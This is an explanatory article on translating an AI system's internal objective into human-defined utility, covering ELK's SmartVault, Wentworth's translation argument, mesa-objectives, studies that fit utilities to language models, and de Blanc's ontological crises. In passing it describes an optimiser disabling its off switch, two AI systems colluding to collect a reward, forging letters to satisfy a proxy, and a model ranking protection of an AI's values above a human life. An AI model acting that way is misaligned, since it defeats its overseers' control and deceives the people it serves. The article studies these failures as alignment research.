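# Translating between an AI system's internal objective and human-defined utility

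## What the mapping is and why one is needed

An AI system that chooses between courses of action compares them using an internal measure, computed over states of the world that it represents in its own variables. The people who use it describe the same world in ordinary concepts and have their own ranking of possible outcomes. Any claim that the system pursues what people want therefore depends on a mapping between the two descriptions. A good deal of work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, goes into building such mappings and finding where they fail.

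*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the vault's many actuators, so an AI system operates them. A trained predictor takes the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera would show next. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good by human standards. Many of the sequences are too complicated for the owner to follow. The owner wants the diamond to be safe, but the predictor contains only the variables that turned out to be useful for predicting video.

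To make the gap exact, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both parties model the world with a Bayes net, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The owner's net has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. Translating is then easy. One finds the position that holds the diamond, checks which of the owner's options covers those coordinates, and sets the owner's node to that option. Christiano and colleagues concede that no real network will be this tidy, but they use the Bayes net as a test case that any general solution ought to handle. ARC's announcement of their report, *ARC's first technical report*, identifies the core difficulty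 as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Adding sensors does not remove the need for a translation, because a capable system might tamper with them and because people may be unable to interpret the data even when it is intact. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its camera feed and LiDAR readings (distances measured by laser) to a human operator. The drone's software uses the LiDAR points to infer the shape and distance of nearby objects, but the operator cannot interpret them. The drone and the operator have the same data and differ only in their models.

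### Terms and notation

| Term | Meaning | In the SmartVault |
|---|---|---|
| World model (ontology) | The set of states, objects and rules in which an agent represents its surroundings | For the system, the contents of each position; for the owner, the diamond's whereabouts |
| Internal objective, V | Whatever measure the system's decisions in fact tend to increase, whether designers wrote it in or training produced it | The score by which the search ranks action sequences |
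| External utility, U | A ranking or scoring of outcomes that people define in their own concepts and want the system to serve | Diamond in the vault ranks above diamond gone |
| Proxy | A measurable quantity that designers optimise in place of the external utility | How good the predicted footage looks to a human evaluator |
| Translation map, φ | A function, possibly probabilistic, from states of the system's world model to states of the human's | The look-up from coordinates to "Inside the SmartVault" |

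Let S be the set of states in the system's world model and H the set of states in the human's. The mapping φ takes each s in S to a state φ(s) in H, and U takes each state in H to a number. Their composition, (U∘φ)(s) = U(φ(s)), applies the human utility to the system's states. If s lists every object in the vault and its location, φ(s) might be "Inside the SmartVault" and U(φ(s)) might be 10. If φ is probabilistic, it gives each h in H a probability φ(h|s), and (U∘φ)(s) becomes the average of U(h) weighted by those probabilities.

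The SmartVault's internal objective is the proxy, because its search is designed to maximise predicted human approval. A system that learns its objective in training may end up with a V that matches neither the proxy nor U. Friedl and colleagues stress that a training objective can depend only on things the developers observe, which is why designers resort to proxies. They imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Without measurements of sunshine, nobody can score the system's answers about sunshine against the truth.

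The notation also assumes that U exists. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists "something to align to" among the ingredients that the Alignment Research Center's programme needs, described there as a mathematically well-defined function that scores the goodness of a model's outputs, or perhaps of states of the world. The function may be slow and impractical to compute, but it has to exist. The notation likewise assumes that the system has a V.

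### Writing a utility in, reading an objective out

People use the map for two purposes. One is to express human utility in the system's terms, so that the system has something to maximise. This is always possible given φ and U, because U∘φ assigns a number to every state the system can represent.

The other job is to read the system's objective in human terms, and φ may be too coarse for this even when it is good enough for expressing U over the system's states. A faithful reading would be a function W on the human's states such that V = W∘φ, which exists only if V gives the same score to all the system states that φ sends to the same human state. Suppose V scores the vault slightly higher when the diamond sits six centimetres to the left. Both positions translate to "Inside the SmartVault", so the owner can't explain the difference in those terms. The owner can learn finer concepts, which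 enlarges H, or settle for the average of V over all the system states that φ sends to each human state, which depends on how likely each system state is.

### Concepts and valuation

A system can differ from its users in its concepts (which states it represents) or in its valuation (how it ranks those states).

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates a conceptual mismatch. A very simple predictor of the vault's cameras might represent the diamond as a basic object that persists over time. A more complex one might contain only detailed physics, in which the diamond is one of the stable patterns of atoms that reflect photons. Both could predict the same footage. For the simple predictor, φ is close to a relabelling, but for the complex one someone has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond.

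A short definition may not be enough to translate some concepts. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, machine-learning researcher Been Kim compares alignment to explaining *jeong*, a Korean word for something that grows between people over time. A foreigner needs to learn a lot about Korean culture before the word makes sense, and Kim expects the gap to be wider with machines, which do not share even basics such as having families or wanting to survive.

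Writing φ as a function from S to H therefore assumes that the human's distinctions can be recovered from the system's. The post *core assumptions of elk* argues that the diamond case depends on this assumption, because the problem has no solution unless "diamond" is a usable concept in both world models. The post adds a requirement that the concept be useful to both parties for roughly the same reasons, though it also gives an argument against this requirement. One could track the footballer Messi with a GPS device, which works because he moves continuously, or through the internet, which works because it is full of facts about his tournaments and personal life. Someone who understood one method might not recognise the other as a representation of where he is.

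Even with a perfect φ, the system can value outcomes differently from the owner. It might represent "Inside a robber's pack" exactly as the owner does and still score it above "Inside the SmartVault". From outside, this failure can look the same as a mismatch in representation. If the diamond disappears, the system may have counted a glass replica as the diamond, or its score may never have depended on the diamond at all.

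### What would count as a match

The weakest criterion of success is that the system never prefers one outcome to another when the human has the opposite preference. In symbols, no states s and t have both V(s) > V(t) and U(φ(s)) < U(φ(t)). Where the human is indifferent between two states, V may rank them in any order.

Requiring equality, V = U∘φ, is unnecessarily strict. Doubling every score or adding 5 to all of them would break the equality without changing the system's choices. The system also has to pick which of two motors closes the vault door, even though the owner has no preference. But the weak criterion, that the system never prefers the wrong outcome, is too permissive. A system whose V is the same for every state meets it, yet scores a theft as highly as any other outcome. A stricter version rules out such a system by requiring V(s) > V(t) whenever U(φ(s)) > U(φ(t)).

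Even the stricter version is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the owner gives 10 to a safe diamond, 9 to a scratched one and 0 to a stolen one, while the system gives them 10, 1 and 0. Both rank the outcomes in the same order. Suppose also that the choice is between a certain scratch and an even chance that the diamond ends up safe or stolen. The gamble averages 5 on both scales, so the owner takes the scratch (9 against 5) and a system that maximises its expected score takes the gamble (5 against 1).

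If the weak criterion must hold for every such gamble as well as for sure outcomes, and the owner also ranks gambles by expected utility, the criterion comes close to requiring equality. V must either be constant or equal U∘φ times a positive number, perhaps plus a constant. This rules out even a preference between motors that was harmless when outcomes were certain. A system that scores a safe diamond at 10.1 with one motor and 10 with the other, and a stolen diamond at 0, will accept almost a 1% risk of theft to get the motor it prefers.

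### Translation as the central problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Alignment as Translation* (2020) that the central problem of alignment is translating between human concepts and a system's world model. He reasons that computing power and data keep getting cheaper, and that if both were free, software would have a perfect microscopic model of the world and could answer any query about it. The remaining bottleneck would be an interface for specifying what people want. The model would predict both the air vibrations that make up the spoken word "cat" and the cells of a cat, but nothing in it would connect the two.

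One commenter doubted that an AI's model would be so low-level, since human models contain entities at many levels and a machine's probably would too. Wentworth agreed that systems with limited computing power will often learn models with many levels. But he replied that translating into a machine's high-level concepts is easier only to the extent that they resemble human ones, and that the only reason to expect a resemblance is that the low-level structure of the world leads both to the same concepts. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the AI having unlimited computing power.

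Wentworth then goes through five approaches, and compares each with an English speaker trying to get through to Korean speakers.

People can translate by hand, as programmers do now, but even a "high-level" language like Python has no notion of an oak tree. Better tools would help, as a dictionary and a spell-checker do, but anyone who could write the dictionary entry for "tree" in terms of low-level observables would already have most of an automatic translator. A third approach is to give examples and let the system interpolate, as machine learning does. Wentworth likens this to pointing at trees and saying "tree" to people who have not realised they are in a language lesson. Nothing guarantees that the system will generalise as humans do.

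The fourth approach uses incentives. The Korean speakers get no instructions and are paid whenever they happen to translate correctly. This requires someone who can recognise a correct translation, so the problem becomes translating English into incentives. Wentworth mentions a possible trick in which one group translates into Korean, another translates back, and both are rewarded if the result matches the original. A commenter worked out what this might look like with two AI systems, one that acts on instructions and one that reports to the human what it saw. The pair could collect the reward if the first simply wrote the instructions down and the second read them out.

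That leaves having the AI do the translating, which Wentworth thinks will probably happen eventually. But this is circular, because the instruction "translate what I want into your terms" is itself a high-level human idea that somebody has to put into the machine's terms before the machine can act on it. In the analogy, the Korean speaker first has to understand "please learn this language". Wentworth still counts this as progress, since one instruction is much less to translate than everything people might ever want. But people have to translate that instruction themselves, and if they get it wrong, nothing that depends on it will work.

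Language models that follow requests in plain English weaken the circularity argument as it applies to concepts. A commenter on *Alignment as Translation* anticipated this, arguing that the translation cannot be harder than building general intelligence because natural language is a central part of that intelligence. A model that has learned from human writing may well represent what people mean by "please learn this language". But its internal objective need not depend on that representation, so the circularity argument still applies to the step that connects the two. Another commenter added that an AI that understood people as well as other people do would still face the problems of interpretation that make law so contentious.

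Rohin Shah raised a different objection when he summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter in April 2020. He liked the view but doubted that translation was the central problem, because it seemed important to him that the AI is optimising something. If bad translations were the main source of risk, he would prefer an undo button or an off switch, so that people could stop a system that misunderstood a request and started doing something strange. Optimisation undermines this remedy, because the highest-scoring plans a system finds may begin by disabling the button.

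Wentworth replied in the comments that what makes alignment hard is different from what makes AI dangerous. Extreme capability makes a system dangerous. Optimisation is sufficient for danger but not necessary, since a confusing interface on a nuclear silo would be dangerous without it. An AI that could make large, irreversible changes faster than anyone could react, and that surprised its users about as often as the systems of 2020 did, would be a serious hazard even if it had no goals. Its errors might be harder to catch in advance, because no search would be driving it into the corner cases where the specification fails.

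Shah accepted much of this but still favoured making systems slow and their actions reversible, arguing that these concepts are probably easier to translate than everything people want. Wentworth answered that there will be market demand for fast and irreversible actions, that "reversible" is another human concept that needs translating, and that people may not understand what is happening well enough to intervene. They traced their remaining disagreement to how much of the value and risk lies in rare cases, and therefore how useful a 95% accurate dictionary would be.

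Wentworth's best argument, made in a reply to another commenter, is that translation has to happen somewhere in every scheme, whether the AI is a tool without goals, a utility maximiser or a hierarchy of systems. This is a good argument that φ is necessary, but it doesn't show that a correct φ is sufficient, because a system could have one and still rank outcomes by a V unrelated to U∘φ. Shah is right to object to the word "central", but a translation is still needed.

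## Whether the system and its users each have an objective to translate

A language model may have no single internal objective V, and a person may have no single utility function U. The translation φ is possible only if both exist.

### Three meanings of "objective"

A system's objective can mean the signal that trained it, a goal that it learned, or a function that describes how it behaves. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave these separate names in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The base objective is the criterion that training uses to choose between possible models, such as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training may produce a model that itself searches through possible plans for the one that scores highest, and the mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to score them. The behavioural objective is the objective an ideal observer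 would infer from the model's actions.

In one example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent might head for a door or for a red object. Programmers write the base objective, which is used to train the agent, but not the mesa-objective, which the agent learns. Knowing how they trained the agent therefore does not settle what V, its mesa-objective, is.

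The system may have no mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it runs a search internally. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because the search for a design that would do so was carried out by a person. They also assume that a system that does search will have a coherent objective, though they admit that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

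### Why some utility function always fits

A behavioural objective, by contrast, always exists. Suppose π(h) is the action a system takes after history h, and u(h, a) is 1 if a = π(h) and 0 otherwise. Then the system maximises u whatever it does. Even a bottle cap has an objective in this sense, which is to behave as it does. If V is whatever measure a system's decisions tend to increase, u qualifies, so every system has a V, and merely having one doesn't distinguish a system from any other.

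Nobody can use u to predict anything, because writing it down requires knowing every action in advance. It also scores actions, whereas φ translates states of the world. The remedy is to let the function score only outcomes, which rules out some behaviour. For example, a system that reliably picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea is not maximising any score for the three drinks. Economists have an exact version of this test for purchases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts Afriat's 1967 proof that a finite set of choices fits a concave utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP, an axiom that forbids certain cycles. The survey recommends such tests as diagnostics but warns against treating a pass as evidence that a language model has a stable utility function.

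Language models have a utility of their own in a trivial sense. A model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) interprets these scores as utilities with random noise. This interpretation fits any model with logits, so it becomes a substantive claim only with further restrictions, such as transitivity. Another restriction is that the model always picks one of the options it was offered. This fails if the model samples with any randomness, because every token in its vocabulary then has some chance of being chosen.

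A utility function over outcomes is informative if people can fit it to some of a system's choices and use it to predict others. It is more informative if it still predicts the system's choices when the question changes, and when the system is doing a task instead of answering questions about its preferences.

### Utilities fitted to language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each model was shown two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. Each pair tested appeared in both orders, usually ten times in each order. Because there are 124,750 possible pairs, an algorithm chose which to test, concentrating on outcomes with similar scores and outcomes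 that had appeared in few comparisons.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that a language model picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = F( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, x wins about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. Random answers would produce cyclic preferences in a quarter of all trios of outcomes, but the largest models' answers did so in less than 1%. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also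 predict the utilities from the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes internally. This shows that the network contains information about the utilities, but not that the model's choices depend on it.

In the values fitted to GPT-4o's choices, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

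The outcomes in this experiment are English sentences, so the fitted function scores states that people have already described in their own concepts. This makes it a candidate for W, the reading of the system's objective in human terms, and the method does not need to construct φ. The method does assume that the model's choices depend only on what the sentences describe. If the wording or the setting also affects those choices, the function describes how the model responds to a questionnaire rather than what its objective is.

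### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed the questions within software-engineering logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. The order of the options did matter in close cases, where models tended to pick the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that always picking "A" expresses indifference. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, which made the utilities fit better.

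A forced choice gives a model no direct way to indicate indifference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the preferences between countries did not replicate once they added a neutral option. They also gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for a number in place of the full text. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. Answers to moral dilemmas can be just as sensitive to how the question is posed. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that rewording trolley problems shifted answers by 69 to 100 percentage points, though a few dilemmas are a weaker test than a utility function fitted to thousands of choices.

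Changing the task has a larger effect than rephrasing the question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the utility experiment with 50 outcomes and five models. They asked each question both on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts (1 would mean identical orders), but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but in none of them when it had no task.

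For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. Ratios become erratic when one of the utilities is near zero, so the median is a better guide than the extremes, which exceeded 100. This calculation also differs from the one comparing Japanese and American lives, which used curves fitted to varying numbers of lives. The result still matters for translation because choices between gambles depend on the distances between scores, as in the scratched diamond example, and those distances are the part of a language model's fitted utility that depends most on context.

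A model's choices may also mix several orderings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items. One set used dilemmas in which a runaway car must kill one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If a model had one ordering with the same independent noise on every item, and it usually chose x over y and y over z, then it should choose x over z at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain, even with the wording and order of the question held fixed.

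The finding does not quite refute the Thurstonian fit, which allows each outcome its own variance and so can explain some of these violations. It cannot explain a cycle like the athlete's, because under the fit x beats y more than half the time only if μ(x) is greater than μ(y). Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of orderings instead. On the car dilemmas, describing DeepSeek-R1 14B took the equivalent of almost five orderings, while describing Gemma 4 31B took only one, so a single V may describe some models well and others poorly.

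Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, start from the philosophical point that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that the important test is whether it extends to new ones. They took outcomes from the original experiment and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, by varying one property. They then compared each version with the same 30 unrelated statements. A better version should never win less often against a given statement than a worse one. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences met this condition, although the models picked the better version 97.3% of the time when they saw two versions side by side.

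This test is severe because each step rests on 20 trials, so one changed answer can fail a sequence. Most sequences did show a clear trend. But the test's severity does not as easily explain why coherence did not rise with model size. The full-sized GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 54.1%. Letting the models reason before answering raised these scores to 58.6% and 74.3%.

All of these experiments ask models to choose between descriptions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether the preferences affect anything beyond those choices. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices across seven models. The researchers then framed writing tasks as competitions and told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it ranked either high or low. Blinded judges preferred the entry written for the high-ranked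 outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to write better entries, since an explicit appeal to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. They may have treated the prize as fiction, but they did not ignore prizes altogether, because their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful.

Games also let researchers compare stated preferences with actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict the final round of several games, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The most consistent mismatch was in how much money the model itself ended up with.

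For the language models in these studies, V depends on the context c, so it is better written V_c. The V_c agree on broad matters, such as ranking saving lives above receiving money, but differ on close comparisons and on how much one outcome is worth in terms of another. A translation of V therefore holds for the contexts in which V was measured, and applying it elsewhere is extrapolation.

### What human utilities refer to

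On the human side, the first difficulty is that people care about things they cannot observe directly. Someone may want a forest to survive or a friend to be happy, but the trees and the friend's happiness are latent variables, which people infer from what they see and hear. U takes these variables as its inputs. If it took observations instead, a system could satisfy it with old photographs of a forest that had since burned down. The system therefore has to find what in the world a person's latent variables refer to, and some of them may refer to nothing. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem.

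Suppose Tom has exchanged letters for years with three sisters who take turns writing as one woman, Anna. He believes Anna is real and wants her to be happy. His model of the world has a variable for her happiness, which he infers from the letters, and U rises with it. An AI system that wants to help Tom knows about the sisters, and its world model has a separate variable for each sister's happiness. It is choosing between plan P, which would leave the sisters' happiness at 9, 9 and 3 out of 10, and plan Q, which would leave all three at 6.

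| What "Anna's happiness" translates to | Plan P | Plan Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since Anna does not exist | No value | No value | None |
| The sisters' average happiness | 7 | 6 | P |
| The happiness of the least happy sister | 3 | 6 | Q |
| How cheerful the letters sound | Depends on the letters | Depends on the letters | Whichever yields cheerful letters, or forge them |

Tom's U doesn't determine which of these readings is right, because he formed it in a model that had only one woman in it. More data about the sisters would not help the system either, since its model already includes how happy each sister is. U∘φ gives a number to every state only if φ is defined on every state, and here somebody has to choose the definition.

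The system could work out what concepts Tom has, adjust them in ways he would endorse on reflection, and use the adjusted versions, but this assumes that his reflection has a definite result. For most concepts the approach works well. Learning that tables are mostly empty space, for example, gives nobody a reason to stop wanting one. The system can likewise use its own knowledge of who writes the letters while keeping Tom's concern for the person behind them. But once Tom learns who writes them, he might decide that he cares about all three sisters, or only about the one who wrote the letters he liked best, or he might feel deceived and lose interest in all of them. His reaction could depend on how he finds out, and then the system would be choosing part of U when it chose how to tell him.

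### The case against a single human utility function

Even when all of a person's values exist, assigning one number to each outcome may be the wrong way to represent them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute four premises behind aligning AI with preferences.

One assumption is that people approximately maximise a utility function U. Machine learning usually formalises this by assuming that the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is its expected utility. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. With β = 1 and two options worth 2 and 1, a person would pick the better one about 73% of the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes are systematic. For example, people fear losses more than they value equal gains, and they respond to how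 a question is framed. Treating such errors as noise leads to inferring the wrong U. Separately, there are theorems that limit what anyone can infer about a reward function from behaviour.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people have utility functions. A utility function has to rank every pair of outcomes, but people's values may be incommensurable. Suppose a woman cannot choose between a job in Oslo near her family and a more interesting one in Lisbon. If she were indifferent, an extra €100 a year in Oslo would decide it. If she still can't choose, no single score for each job describes her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives such as giving each outcome an interval or several separate scores, which can leave some pairs unranked. Rewards computed from the current state also can't express preferences about how things unfold over time. For example, whether a patient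 should take a pill now depends on whether he has already taken one today, and the reward can't reflect this unless somebody builds that history into the state.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the claim that rational agents maximise expected utility and that designers should build AI systems that do. They argue that rationality does not require globally coherent preferences, and that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. On their view, designers could build tools whose preferences are coherent within a task but do not fit a single utility function, and the unstable preferences of language models are not necessarily a defect. Ajayi and colleagues disagree, because they think people can't trust an agent whose choices in one case do not indicate what it will do in another.

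Defining alignment with one person as satisfying that person's preferences treats those preferences as fixed, complete, and independent of context and of other people. If the preferences change over time, or differ between work and home, it's unclear which ones the system should satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant follow the standards of a good assistant, and that a narrower system follow the standards appropriate to its task.

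Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each kind of AI system with norms negotiated by the people it affects, rather than with their combined preferences. A total of stated preferences may not track anyone's welfare or what is morally acceptable. It is also intractable to optimise, and it gives people an incentive to misreport what they want.

The best defence of U is that it only has to work over a limited range of outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that reward learning is acceptable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. The SmartVault's owner can probably say how much risk of theft is worth taking to avoid a scratch, and a utility function describes the owner well over that range. The same owner may have no answer about how many diamonds an injured guard is worth. The translation is therefore reliable only while the system's plans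 lead to outcomes within the range where U is a good approximation. A system that searches through many unusual plans may well find one that leads outside it.

Software agents increasingly get a local U by asking a language model what their user would pay for things. If a model estimates that a user would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, it should also estimate that the user would pay $20 to swap the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran checks of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarises the answers. The inconsistency is in the model's estimates, so it would arise even for a user whose preferences were coherent.

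Norms would need translating too, as Wentworth argued is true of every alignment scheme. The norm "A good assistant does not mislead the person it works for" uses human concepts, and a system can follow it only if something in its own world model corresponds to misleading someone.

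## Carrying a utility function from one world model to another

Suppose designers have written an adequate utility function for a system, using the states of a world model they understand. The system then learns a better model with different states. The old function doesn't assign scores to the new states, so the system can't compare plans until it has a translation. Peter de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where its designers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

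Forbidding the agent to change its model would not help. The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* describes hypothetical designers who want as much diamond as possible and know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. They define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms and let the agent consider only universes in which atoms are basic. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation available to it is that an enormous computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation.

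New physics is an extreme case. According to Arbital, the problem is likely to appear much earlier, because a system will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it changes its view of what they are made of.

### De Blanc's construction

In de Blanc's setup, programmers specify a utility function over one model that they can read, and a procedure translates it to other models before anyone turns the agent on. He works with an old model, O₀, and a new model, O₁, each with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation. Both the transitions and the observations can be random.

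Each model has a transition matrix Tˣ for each action x, with one column per state. Each column lists the probabilities of the possible next states. Each model also has an output matrix A, where the column for each state lists the probabilities of the possible observations. A subscript 0 or 1 shows which model a matrix belongs to.

The map φ from new states to old ones is a matrix in which each new state has a column of probabilities over the old states. U scores the old states, so U∘φ gives each new state the probability-weighted average of those scores. Here the old model represents the human's model, and the new one represents the system's.

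De Blanc sets three conditions on φ. First, φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not the names of their states. Second, if the models are identical apart from those names, φ should pair each state with its counterpart. Third, if the models are nearly identical, φ should come close to such a pairing. The third condition matters most in practice, since an agent has no reason to switch to a model identical to its own. De Blanc expects this condition to apply because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other.

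To make "close to a pairing" exact, he adds a second map, ψ, from the old states to the new. (He writes it as φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.) Each model should be able to simulate the other. To simulate an action in the new model, φ translates the current state into the old model, the old model applies the action, and ψ translates the result back. The outcome, ψT₀ˣφ, should be close to the new model's own prediction, T₁ˣ. In the other direction, φT₁ˣψ should be close to T₀ˣ. The observations the models predict should also be similar, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ψ to A₀.

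He measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ p(i) log( p(i) / q(i) ).

This is the average, over outcomes that occur with the true probabilities, of how far the approximation's log-probability falls below the true one. It is zero when the distributions agree and infinite when q rules out something that can happen. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. He chooses φ and ψ to minimise

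Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

His printed formula has an extra map in each observation term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible, but his text describes the terms above.

### Four locations that turn out to be five

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

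De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It found several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New 1 (left end) | New 2 | New 3 (middle) | New 4 | New 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

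The middle location is the hardest to translate. In the new model, an agent that moves right from there always arrives at new 4. The map φ splits the middle about equally between old 2 and old 3, and a step right in the old model leads from these to old 3 and old 4. The published ψ translates old 3 as new 4 with probability 0.715 and as the middle with probability 0.283, and it translates old 4 as new 5. The simulation therefore assigns 36% to new 4, the correct answer, 50% to new 5, the right end, and 14% to staying in the middle. This column adds log(1/0.36), or about 1.02 using natural logarithms, to the total mismatch.

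When U is highest at the right end, the translation works. U∘φ is the bottom row of the table, so the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc thinks this is the most plausible answer. The only other answer he considers even barely plausible is one step short of the right end, because the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

He also notes that translating a location to the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the locations at the ends. The old model's two inner locations return to themselves about 85% of the time, but the new model's middle location does so only 27.6% of the time. Some loss is unavoidable because five locations can't all be recovered exactly after being translated into a model with only four.

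### When an old concept splits

Now suppose the designers had wanted the agent at the second location instead. U∘φ is then the second row of the table, which gives 1 to new 2 and 0.503 to the middle, a value nobody chose. The 0.503 makes no difference if the agent can walk to new 2, but it does when the agent has to gamble. If the agent must choose between the middle for certain and an even chance of new 2 or the right end, it takes the middle, because 0.503 is more than the gamble's expected utility of 0.5.

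Even this preference is accidental. If we reflect both corridors and swap left with right, de Blanc's solution becomes another that fits exactly as well but gives the middle a utility of 0.496. An agent using that solution would take the gamble.

The 0.503 measures how closely one state's role resembles another's, but averaging treats it as a probability. Averaging would be correct if the agent didn't know where it was. An agent that thinks it equally likely to be at a location worth 1 or one worth 0 should expect 0.5. But this agent knows it is in the middle of a five-location corridor, and no further observation could show that the middle is "really" old 2 or old 3, which belong to a mistaken model. De Blanc distinguishes uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about which state the world is in, and the middle location involves neither.

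The designers' intended meaning remains uncertain. In the four-location corridor, the second location is both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the five-location corridor, those two descriptions refer to different locations.

| Way of scoring | New 1 | New 2 | Middle | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the left end | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two steps from the right end | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
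| Average of those two readings | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower score of those two readings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| De Blanc's map | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

De Blanc's map gives new 2 full utility instead of averaging the two readings, though new 2 is worthless if the designers meant two steps from the right end. Averaging would leave the agent indifferent between new 2 and the middle, even though under either reading one of them is worthless. Taking the lower of each state's two scores is the cautious rule, but here it leaves the agent with nothing to aim for.

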